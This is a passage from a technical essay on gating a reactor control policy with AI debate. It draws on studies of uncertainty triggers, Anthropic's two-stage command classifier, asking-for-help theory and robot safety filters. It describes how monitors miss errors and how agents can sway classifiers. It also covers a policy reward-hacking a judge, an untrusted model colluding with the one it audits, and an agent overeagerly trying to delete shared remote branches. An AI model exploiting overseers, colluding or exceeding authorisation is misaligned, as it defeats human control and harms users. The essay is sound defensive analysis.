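| 332 (14%), where confidence was 0.70 or lower | 84 | 48 | 0.585 |
| All 2,407 | 249 | 236 | 0.561 |

Debating every case gave almost the same macro-F1 as debating none. If the 332 uncertain cases had the same results in both runs, debating the other 2,075 improved 165 answers and made 188 worse. Baba and Chudziak explain that the first model was usually right when it was confident, so one debater had to argue plausibly for a wrong label, and the judge sometimes accepted the argument. A debater assigned to oppose a good valve setting could mislead a judge in the same way.

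The gain from the gate may be smaller than it looks. Baba and Chudziak chose the 0.70 threshold after comparing results on the same test cases. Raising it to 0.75 sent 48% of cases to debate and lowered the score to 0.571. The stronger model scored 0.578 without any debate, and nobody has tested whether 0.585 is significantly better. The result also comes from a single collection of essays.

In *iMAD*, Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026) trained a small neural network to decide when to trigger a debate. The language model first answers a question, argues for an alternative answer, and states its confidence in both. The network then bases its decision on 41 features of this text, such as hedging words and sentence complexity. Fan and colleagues trained it on two question sets and tested it on six others, three of which appear below.

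| Questions | One model | Debate on every question | Debate on selected questions | Correctable errors the trigger missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams | 76.6% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 40% |
| School mathematics | 71.3% | 76.4% | 84.8% | 15% |
| Professional exams | 86.8% | 89.5% | 89.2% | 51% |

On the medical questions, selective debate used an average of 1,300 tokens, compared with 4,034 for debating every question. The large gain in mathematics came mainly from avoiding harmful debates. Debating every problem corrected 19.1% of the answers but changed 14.0% from right to wrong, whereas selective debate corrected 16.2% and changed only 2.7% from right to wrong.

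The last column, calculated from the published results, gives the share of errors that a debate would have corrected but the trigger did not send to debate. These misses are a safety concern. If the reactor's trigger missed half of all hazards, the combined catch rate would fall from 72% to 40%. Fan and colleagues designed their trigger to save tokens as well as to raise accuracy, so a plant could set a more cautious threshold and run more debates.

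*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim et al., 2026) uses the probabilities of the tokens in a model's answer to decide when to debate it. If any token was unlikely, or the model spread its probability over many alternatives, a second model challenges the answer and the first can revise it. If the first model is still uncertain, other models join one at a time. On 500 mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 80.0% to 87.2% and used about 1.6 times as many tokens. A full debate among three models used 17 times as many and lowered accuracy to 74.8%. A majority vote over seven separate answers reached 86.4%, so the method's main advantage over voting was that it used fewer tokens.

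They also prove a lower limit on the gain in accuracy from selective debate:

gain ≥ u × ρ × δ

Here u is the share of cases that the trigger escalates, ρ is the chance that a consulted model offers good reasoning towards the right answer, and δ is how much such reasoning raises the first model's chance of being right. If u is 20%, ρ is 50% and δ is 30 percentage points, accuracy rises by at least 3 percentage points. The proof assumes that consultation does not lower accuracy on average when none of the consulted models offers such reasoning. This assumption may not hold if a debater has to argue for a wrong answer.

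### Why a second stage adds misses

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives separate error rates for the two stages of the classifier that checks Claude Code's commands. In the first stage, the classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the command, the same model reviews the same information again and reasons before deciding. This is a low-compute trigger followed by a slower check, though the slower check is not a debate.

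| Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked harmless actions (10,000 real ones) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed overeager actions (52 real ones) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed attempts to leak data (1,000 synthetic ones) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches of a code project, and it tried to delete the shared copies on a remote server.

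The second stage was bound to add misses unless it made no mistakes on dangerous actions. It sees only what the first stage flagged, so it can't recover a dangerous action that the first stage let through, and every dangerous action it clears is a new miss. If the first stage misses a share m of dangerous actions and the second clears a share c of the dangerous ones it sees, then

total misses = m + (1 − m) × c

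If the first stage misses a fraction m of the hazards and the second stage wrongly clears a fraction c of those the first stage flagged, the whole system misses m + (1 − m)c, which can never be less than m. For the reactor, m is 10% and c is 20%, which gives the same 28% of missed hazards as before. In Anthropic's system, the second stage cleared about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but also about 11% of the overeager actions it had correctly flagged. With only 52 examples, the whole system's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

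The first stage should therefore be the more cautious one, as it is in Anthropic's setup. A plant might also let some decisions bypass the debate. If the readings show that the reactor is about to exceed a fixed limit, a refusal that no debater can overturn is safer than one that needs confirmation.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A debate about a plant setting could fail similarly if the judge saw that the setting was risky but approved it because an operator had allowed something similar on an earlier shift.

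Anthropic also hides the agent's own explanations from both stages, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. When Anthropic included the explanations and the results of earlier commands, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. A trigger that uses only plant readings is protected in the same way. A debate exposes the judge to persuasion and relies on the opponent to counter it. This is another reason not to let the policy's arguments influence whether a debate takes place.

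### Confident errors

An uncertainty trigger can't flag a mistake that the policy makes confidently. In the earlier case of a flow meter stuck at a normal reading while the coolant pump slows down, all the networks in an ensemble receive the same false reading and may choose the same valve setting. The readings resemble the training data, so their distance from it is small, and a risk network trained without examples of stuck meters predicts success.

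Such errors can be common in language models. Yoa and colleagues grouped 2,000 answers to mathematics problems by the probability of their least likely token. When that probability was at least 0.99, 85.5% of the answers were correct, compared with 50.9% when it was below 0.5. Confidence was informative, but about one in seven of the most confident answers was wrong. Fan and colleagues also found that wrong answers often had high confidence scores, sometimes higher than those of correct answers. Both studies used fairly old models, and newer ones may judge their own answers better.

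Debate training can itself produce confident errors. If the judge has a blind spot, it rewards the same wrong action every time. The policy then learns to take that action with high confidence, so the trigger doesn't start a debate.

The escalation loop can also turn one wrong verdict into a lasting error. Suppose the judge approves a bad setting in an unfamiliar state. The verdict joins the training data, the policy becomes more confident, and the state no longer counts as unfamiliar, so similar cases stop triggering debates. Developers could reduce this risk by requiring several debates or an engineer's approval before a verdict can make similar states less likely to trigger a debate.

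Debating randomly chosen decisions is a poor way to find rare hazards that the trigger misses. If one decision in 10,000 is hazardous and the trigger misses a tenth of those, only one decision in 100,000 is a missed hazard. A hundred random debates a day would include one about every 1,000 days. Simulating a thousand faults and counting how many set off the trigger is much quicker, but it covers only the faults that engineers thought of.

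Engineers can also check whether the measurements are consistent with each other. As the pump slows, each litre of coolant spends longer in the reactor and leaves hotter. Hotter coolant and a normal flow reading would together imply that more heat was leaving the reactor, even though the reactor was warming up. That contradiction could trigger a debate however confident the policy was, and would give the debaters evidence that the flow meter was wrong.

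### What theory says about asking for help

The trigger should escalate less often as the policy learns. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) works out when an agent can do this safely. At each step, the agent observes a state and either acts alone or asks a mentor what they would do. A catastrophe is any harm the agent can't undo.

Let μ_t(s, a) be the chance of getting through step *t* without a catastrophe if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. The chance of surviving the whole run is the product of these values. The agent's regret is

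(the mentor's chance of surviving the run) − (the agent's chance)

The agent never learns μ_t, because in real life it would only find out whether a catastrophe happened. The goal is for both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question to approach zero as T grows. This is stricter than the low-stakes argument for online training, which only requires the average regret per decision to shrink.

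The agent also needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new states. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If m(s) is the mentor's action in state *s*, then for any two states *s* and *s′*,

|μ_t(s, m(s)) − μ_t(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

An action the mentor took in a similar state is almost as safe in the current one, and L limits how quickly that safety falls as the states get further apart.

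The first theorem is that, even with this assumption, any agent whose share of questions approaches zero has regret approaching 1 in some situations. In those situations, the mentor is certain to survive and the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe.

The proof divides the possible states into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so an answer in one section doesn't help the agent in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent makes a million decisions but asks only 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them, so about 450,000 of its decisions are wrong. Local generalization keeps the average risk of each wrong decision to one in 40,000, but the agent's chance of surviving all of them is only about one in 77,000.

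The second theorem is positive and applies when the mentor's policy is learnable, which means that the agent knows a set of candidate policies that includes the mentor's, and that the set is simple enough to learn from a limited number of examples. One such set contains every rule of the form "cool harder above x degrees", provided that the temperatures don't always fall exactly where the remaining candidates disagree. The sections in the negative theorem aren't learnable, because any action could be the safe one in a given section.

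For learnable policies, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that meets both goals. At random moments, it asks the mentor what to do and gives less weight to candidate policies that would have chosen differently. At other times, it picks a candidate according to the weights and takes that candidate's action, but it asks the mentor instead if the state is too far from every earlier state in which the mentor chose that action. The algorithm makes few mistakes because it learns from the mentor's choices, and the distance rule keeps the harm from each mistake small.

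The original result treats the states as given and compares the agent with the mentor on the same sequence. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended it to processes in which each action affects the states that follow, as in a reactor. The agent's average reward approaches what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Leaving out constants, the number of questions over T steps grows as

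T^((2n + 1) / (2n + 2))

where n is the number of measurements that describe the state. This is less than T, but for large n it is only slightly less. Over the reactor's first year of 31.5 million decisions, it comes to about 18% of decisions with four measurements and 66% with twenty. With four measurements, it would take about 10^23 decisions for the rate to fall to 0.5%. These are worst-case limits, and a plant that keeps returning to similar states could need far fewer questions. But the theorem doesn't justify an escalation rate of 0.5%.

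A debate also differs from the mentor assumed in the proofs. Like the expert in DAgger, the mentor names an action, and does so before the agent has to act. The mentor follows a fixed policy, but a judge may reach different verdicts in identical cases. Regret measures only how much worse the agent is than the mentor, so if debates approve one in five hazardous actions, an agent with no regret is as dangerous as the debates. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest avoiding an application if no such mentor exists.

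Local generalization may be weak in a reactor as well, because the right action can change abruptly near a temperature limit, and L would then have to be very large. The algorithm also has to measure distances between states perfectly, which a stuck sensor would prevent. The 2025 paper says that its algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

They expect that starting with existing data would greatly reduce the number of questions, because the agent would no longer have to ask about every kind of state. For the reactor, that data could come from debates held before deployment, and runtime debates would then be needed only for states the earlier debates didn't cover.

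## Using one overseer for both training and runtime checks

A plant could use the same debaters and judge to train the policy and to check its decisions at runtime. The runtime check may then catch a smaller share of the policy's errors, because training may have already removed the ones it was good at catching. Suppose the trained policy makes one hazardous error in 1,000 decisions. If the check still caught 90% of errors, it would let through one in 10,000 decisions, but if it caught a smaller share of the errors that remain after training, it would let through more.

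Nobody appears to have trained a continuous controller on debates and then compared how it performs with and without a debate at runtime. Researchers have made the equivalent comparison for safety filters, mostly in simulation.

### A robot trained behind its own filter

The closest match is *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026), which trains a policy for a four-legged robot that has to walk past obstacles to a goal. The policy reads 120 laser distance measurements ten times a second and proposes how fast to walk and turn. A filter then simulates the robot slowing to a stop, checks its distance to all 120 measured points at 20 moments over the next four seconds, and combines the results into one safety score. The filter uses a formula to find the smallest correction that keeps the score acceptable. The whole check takes about 2.5 milliseconds.

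The filter stayed on throughout training, so the simulated robot carried out the corrected actions and the policy learned from their results. On the training maps, the finished policy reached the goal in 95.1% of runs with the filter off and in 99.7% with it on. The policy had therefore learned most of what the filter required, but in this case keeping the filter on at runtime still prevented about 94% of the remaining failures.

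Cinun and Hu also tested the robot on layouts it hadn't trained on. The mildest change added obstacles and swapped the start and goal areas, the moderate one narrowed the passages, and the most severe introduced new obstacle shapes and even tighter gaps. The table compares their method with a filter that checks only current distances and with a policy that never had a filter.

| Layout | Filter checks that the robot can stop | Filter checks current distances | No filter |
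|---|---|---|---|
| Mild change | 98.8% | 69.0% | 34.2% |
| Medium change | 88.6% | 48.4% | 20.8% |
| Severe change | 61.4% | 33.8% | 17.4% |
| Real robot, map 1 | 73.3% | 56.7% | 10.0% |
| Real robot, map 2 | 76.7% | 16.7% | 0% |

Another navigation method for legged robots reached 93.8% on the mild change but failed every run on the severe one. The filters were on in all these tests, so the results don't show how well the *SAFTER* policy would have performed on new layouts without them.

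Cinun and Hu show that a good filter can't make up for a badly trained policy. Training normally accounts for how a small change in the policy's proposal would change the filter's correction. In one experiment, they left this out and trained the policy as if every change in its proposal carried straight through to the robot's movement. With the same runtime filter, success on the severe change fell from 61.4% to 6.2%.

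This part of the method may not carry over to debate. Because the filter is a formula, the training algorithm can calculate how the filter's output changes when the proposal changes slightly, but a debate's verdict doesn't provide that information. Debate is also slow. The policy needed about 4 million training steps to reach a 90% success rate, and running a 40-second debate at every step, one after another, would take about five years.

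### Policies that come to depend on the filter

Other policies have done much worse without the filter they trained with. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to cross a flat area with obstacles. They compared training with only a filter to training with a filter and a reward for proposing actions that were already safe. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 policies to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, penalizing some of them whenever the filter intervened. The docking figures below come from one of their filter types.

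| Task | Training | Success with filter off | Success with filter on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an area with obstacles | Filter only | 38.7% | 98.8% |
| Crossing an area with obstacles | Filter and safety reward | 92.7% | 99.0% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Filter only | 34% | 92% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Filter and penalty | 46% | 73% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Filter only | 44% | 50% |
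| Docking in three dimensions | Filter and penalty | 92% | 89% |

The two robots that Yang and colleagues trained looked equally good with the filter on, but switching it off revealed that one had hardly learned to avoid obstacles. That robot succeeded less often than one trained with no safety measures, which succeeded 51.4% of the time. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that policies sometimes become dependent on a filter, that the random seed used in training partly determines whether this happens, and that a penalty makes it less likely.

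The size of the penalty matters too. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) had a simulated drone fly a figure of eight, with a maximum score of 250. When trained with a small penalty for each correction by the safety filter, the drone scored 214 with the filter on and 31 with it off. With a penalty ten times as large, it scored 211 either way, but it still broke the safety limits when the filter was off.

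*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) offers two explanations for this dependence. In its experiments, three simulated robots trained behind a filter collided in 98.3% of runs after the filter was removed. One explanation is that a filter can turn many different proposals into the same safe action, so the policy never learns that some of them were dangerous. The other is that the filter keeps the robots away from near-collisions, so the training data contains few examples of how to get out of one.

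The remedy was to create artificial near-collision states, compute the filter's action in each, and train the policy to copy those actions. The policy also learned from the corrected actions instead of its own proposals. The new policies had no collisions in 1,800 runs without a filter when each robot sensed only its surroundings.

Gadipudi and colleagues also prove that small copying errors don't build up, at least for robots that set their own speed directly. Let h be the distance between a robot and the edge of the safety margin around an obstacle. The filter lets h shrink at a rate of at most α × h, so the robot has to slow down as it gets closer. If the policy never exceeds this rate by more than ν, then

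h ≥ −ν / α

at all times, provided the robot starts outside the margin. With α = 2 per second and ν = 0.1 metres per second, the robot can enter the margin by at most 5 centimetres, however long it runs. The errors have to stay small in the states that the robot actually reaches, so this guarantee also depends on how well the training states cover those in deployment.

Debate training, as described so far, resembles the safety reward more than the filter. A rejected action lowers the policy's reward but isn't replaced, so the policy still sees its consequences. In the experiment with obstacles, a policy trained with the safety reward and no filter succeeded in 91.9% of runs. The policy is therefore mainly at risk of depending on the debate gate if developers put the gate into the training simulation and let it silently replace bad valve settings. If they use it there, they should penalise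 each replacement and test the policy with the gate off.

### Training removes the errors the gate can catch

A policy can also perform well by itself and still gain little from the runtime check. Training against a judge teaches the policy to avoid the errors that judge detects, so a growing share of the remaining errors are ones the judge misses.

Suppose an untrained reactor policy makes 1,000 hazardous errors in a million simulated decisions. The judge can detect 900 of them and would approve the other 100. Training on the judge's verdicts removes 95% of the detectable errors. It also removes 20% of the undetectable ones, because the policy becomes generally better at running the reactor. For simplicity, assume the runtime gate uses the same judge and reaches the same verdicts.

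| Policy | Detectable errors | Undetectable errors | Share the gate catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 900 | 100 | 90% | 100 |
| Trained | 45 | 80 | 36% | 80 |
| Trained, and exploits the judge | 45 | 150 | 23% | 150 |

Training cuts the policy's errors from 1,000 to 125, but the gate now catches only 36% of them, so 80 get through. An engineer who still assumed a 90% catch rate would expect only 12 or 13. If the gate was already in place, training has reduced the hazardous errors reaching the reactor by only a fifth, from 100 to 80.

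In the last row, the policy has also learned to exploit the judge (reward hacking). It still makes 80% fewer errors than the untrained policy, but the reactor is less safe than with the untrained policy behind the same gate. Someone who looked only at the policy's total errors, or only at the gate's rejection rate, would think the plant had become safer.

There is some evidence of this loss of independence in language models. In the mathematics experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the judge's accuracy declined, and a critic slowed the decline, so debate may also slow the loss of independence. But that judge was assessing the solver's work in training, not serving as a runtime check in deployment.

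The robot results are mixed. Cinun and Hu also ran the method from *CBF-RL* on their training maps. Turning its filter on reduced failures only from 9.8% to 9.3%, so the filter could prevent very few of the policy's remaining failures. This matches the invented example, although Cinun and Hu weren't testing for it. Their own filter prevented 94% of its policy's remaining failures, presumably because it had few blind spots on familiar maps and most of those failures came from the policy's imperfect learning.

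The tests with untrained debaters suggest that a debate judge is likely to have more blind spots than a filter that measures distances. A plant's developers should therefore measure what share of the finished policy's errors the gate catches, and identify those errors from simulated outcomes rather than the judge's verdicts. At 125 errors per million decisions, collecting 100 errors would take about 800,000 decisions, or nine days of simulated operation.

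### A gate that doesn't know the policy

A gate can be independent of the policy and still work badly because it was never trained on the kinds of actions the policy proposes. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in learned safety filters for a robot arm, whose tasks included picking up an open bag without spilling the contents.

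Such a filter contains a network that predicts whether an action will lead to failure. Developers usually train this network on the actions of a policy whose only objective is safety. That policy may never grasp the bag, so the network learns little about grasping, lifting or dragging it. Those are the actions the network has to evaluate at runtime. In one case, a conventional filter prevented a spill but also stopped the arm from lifting the bag.

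Nakamura and colleagues mixed actions from the working policy into the training data and made the network's safety scores change more gradually. On the real arm, the rate of safely completed tasks rose from 38% with a conventional filter to 80%. They made both changes together, so this figure doesn't show how much of the increase came from the better data.

A debate gate could have the same weakness. If the critic has practised only on the clumsy valve settings of an early policy, it may be poor at finding the subtler mistakes of the finished one. If it trained only on the finished policy, it would see few serious errors and might forget how to recognise them. *FAITH* (2026) describes a filter for robots that keeps learning as the policy changes and retains earlier unsafe actions and near misses in its training data. Developers could keep a similar archive of bad valve settings for the critic.

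The simplest way to avoid a mismatch is to use the same filter in training and deployment. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) does this with competing robots, whose policies learn to choose tactics that the filter won't need to override. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that this doesn't reduce performance in the long run if the filter prevents every violation and otherwise restricts the policy as little as possible. A debate gate doesn't meet that condition. Using the same gate in training and deployment would still help the policy and the gate work together, but the gate would miss the same kinds of errors in both.

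This conflict is easier to manage if the critic's training cases and their labels come from different sources. The cases should include the finished policy's own actions, so that the critic is trained on the kind of actions it will check. The labels should come from simulated outcomes or inspections of the plant, because labels from the original judge would train the critic to repeat that judge's mistakes.

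### Reusing the debaters as auditors

Rohin Shah, who worked on the Gemini experiments, has suggested that developers could also use the debaters after training. They would run the debate again on especially suspicious actions and hope that it shows why an action is good or bad. This is attractive in a plant because the debaters already exist and would need to examine only a few cases.

Another researcher objected that, if the worry is a small number of catastrophic actions, this amounts to using one untrusted model to monitor another. The two might collude, and the risk is greatest when the same model both proposes and audits actions, as with the solver and critic of Kenton and colleagues. A hidden goal in the solver could then also be present in the critic. Separate networks would avoid this overlap but double the memory needed for training.

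An auditor can also share the policy's failures without intending to deceive. In the tests with untrained debaters, the critic often approved wrong answers that the same model had proposed. For the reactor, the fast policy would probably be a small network and the debaters large language models, so they wouldn't share weights. But the policy would have learned from these debaters' debates, so if they overlooked a problem during training, the policy could get it wrong and the debaters could overlook it again at runtime.

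Training also rewards the debaters for winning, not for giving a fair assessment. Kenton and colleagues tested whether their critic could learn to assess solutions fairly. It learned to classify them accurately when rewarded for correct classifications, using the known answers, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. This may have been partly because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent. So a plant might do better to train a copy of the critic further as a classifier and act on its warnings directly, although this would bypass the weaker judge that developers trust more.

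Such training needs examples of dangerous actions, which are rare in normal operation. Developers would have to create them, and would then usually know the right label without holding a debate. Debate could still help, because a model that has learned to reason well through debate might rely less on accidental features of the artificial examples than a specialised classifier would. Debates could also identify harmless examples that developers had mislabelled as dangerous, which would reduce false alarms. Neither idea has experimental support yet.

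### Checks that training hasn't weakened

In the invented example, repeating the debate with the same judge would catch none of the 80 errors that get through. A different judge might catch some of them, and if it caught half, 40 would remain. But two language models with similar training data may miss similar errors, so developers would have to test how much the judges' mistakes overlap before relying on the second one. If both judges depend on the same flow meter, adding a second meter might help more than adding a second judge.

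Another option is to hold a check back from training. This could be a separate judge, a collection of simulated faults or a panel of engineers, provided that its results never become rewards. Using the check to choose between policies can also make it less reliable. Suppose a policy with a dangerous habit has a 10% chance of passing. If developers train 20 such policies and test each one, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. They would then be selecting a policy whose dangerous habit the check missed, even though they never trained on the check's results. The check therefore becomes less reliable with repeated use, and developers need new simulated faults for the final test.

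Limits calculated from physics have a different advantage, because no amount of training can produce an argument that gets an unsafe action past them. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) added a filter based on an exact simulator to several robot policies. The filter raised the share of safe runs by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points in each of the eight combinations of policy and test, and turned at most seven safe runs unsafe in any one combination. A real plant has no exact simulator, so its limits would need a margin for error.

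The *SAFTER* check, which tests whether a robot could still stop, would adapt fairly easily to a reactor. For each proposed action, the controller would calculate whether fully opening the coolant valve and cutting the feed immediately afterwards would keep the temperature below its limit. The policy could also train against this limit without making it less strict. The check would not cover slow corrosion, poor product quality or any hazard missing from the equations, so the plant would still need a judge for those.
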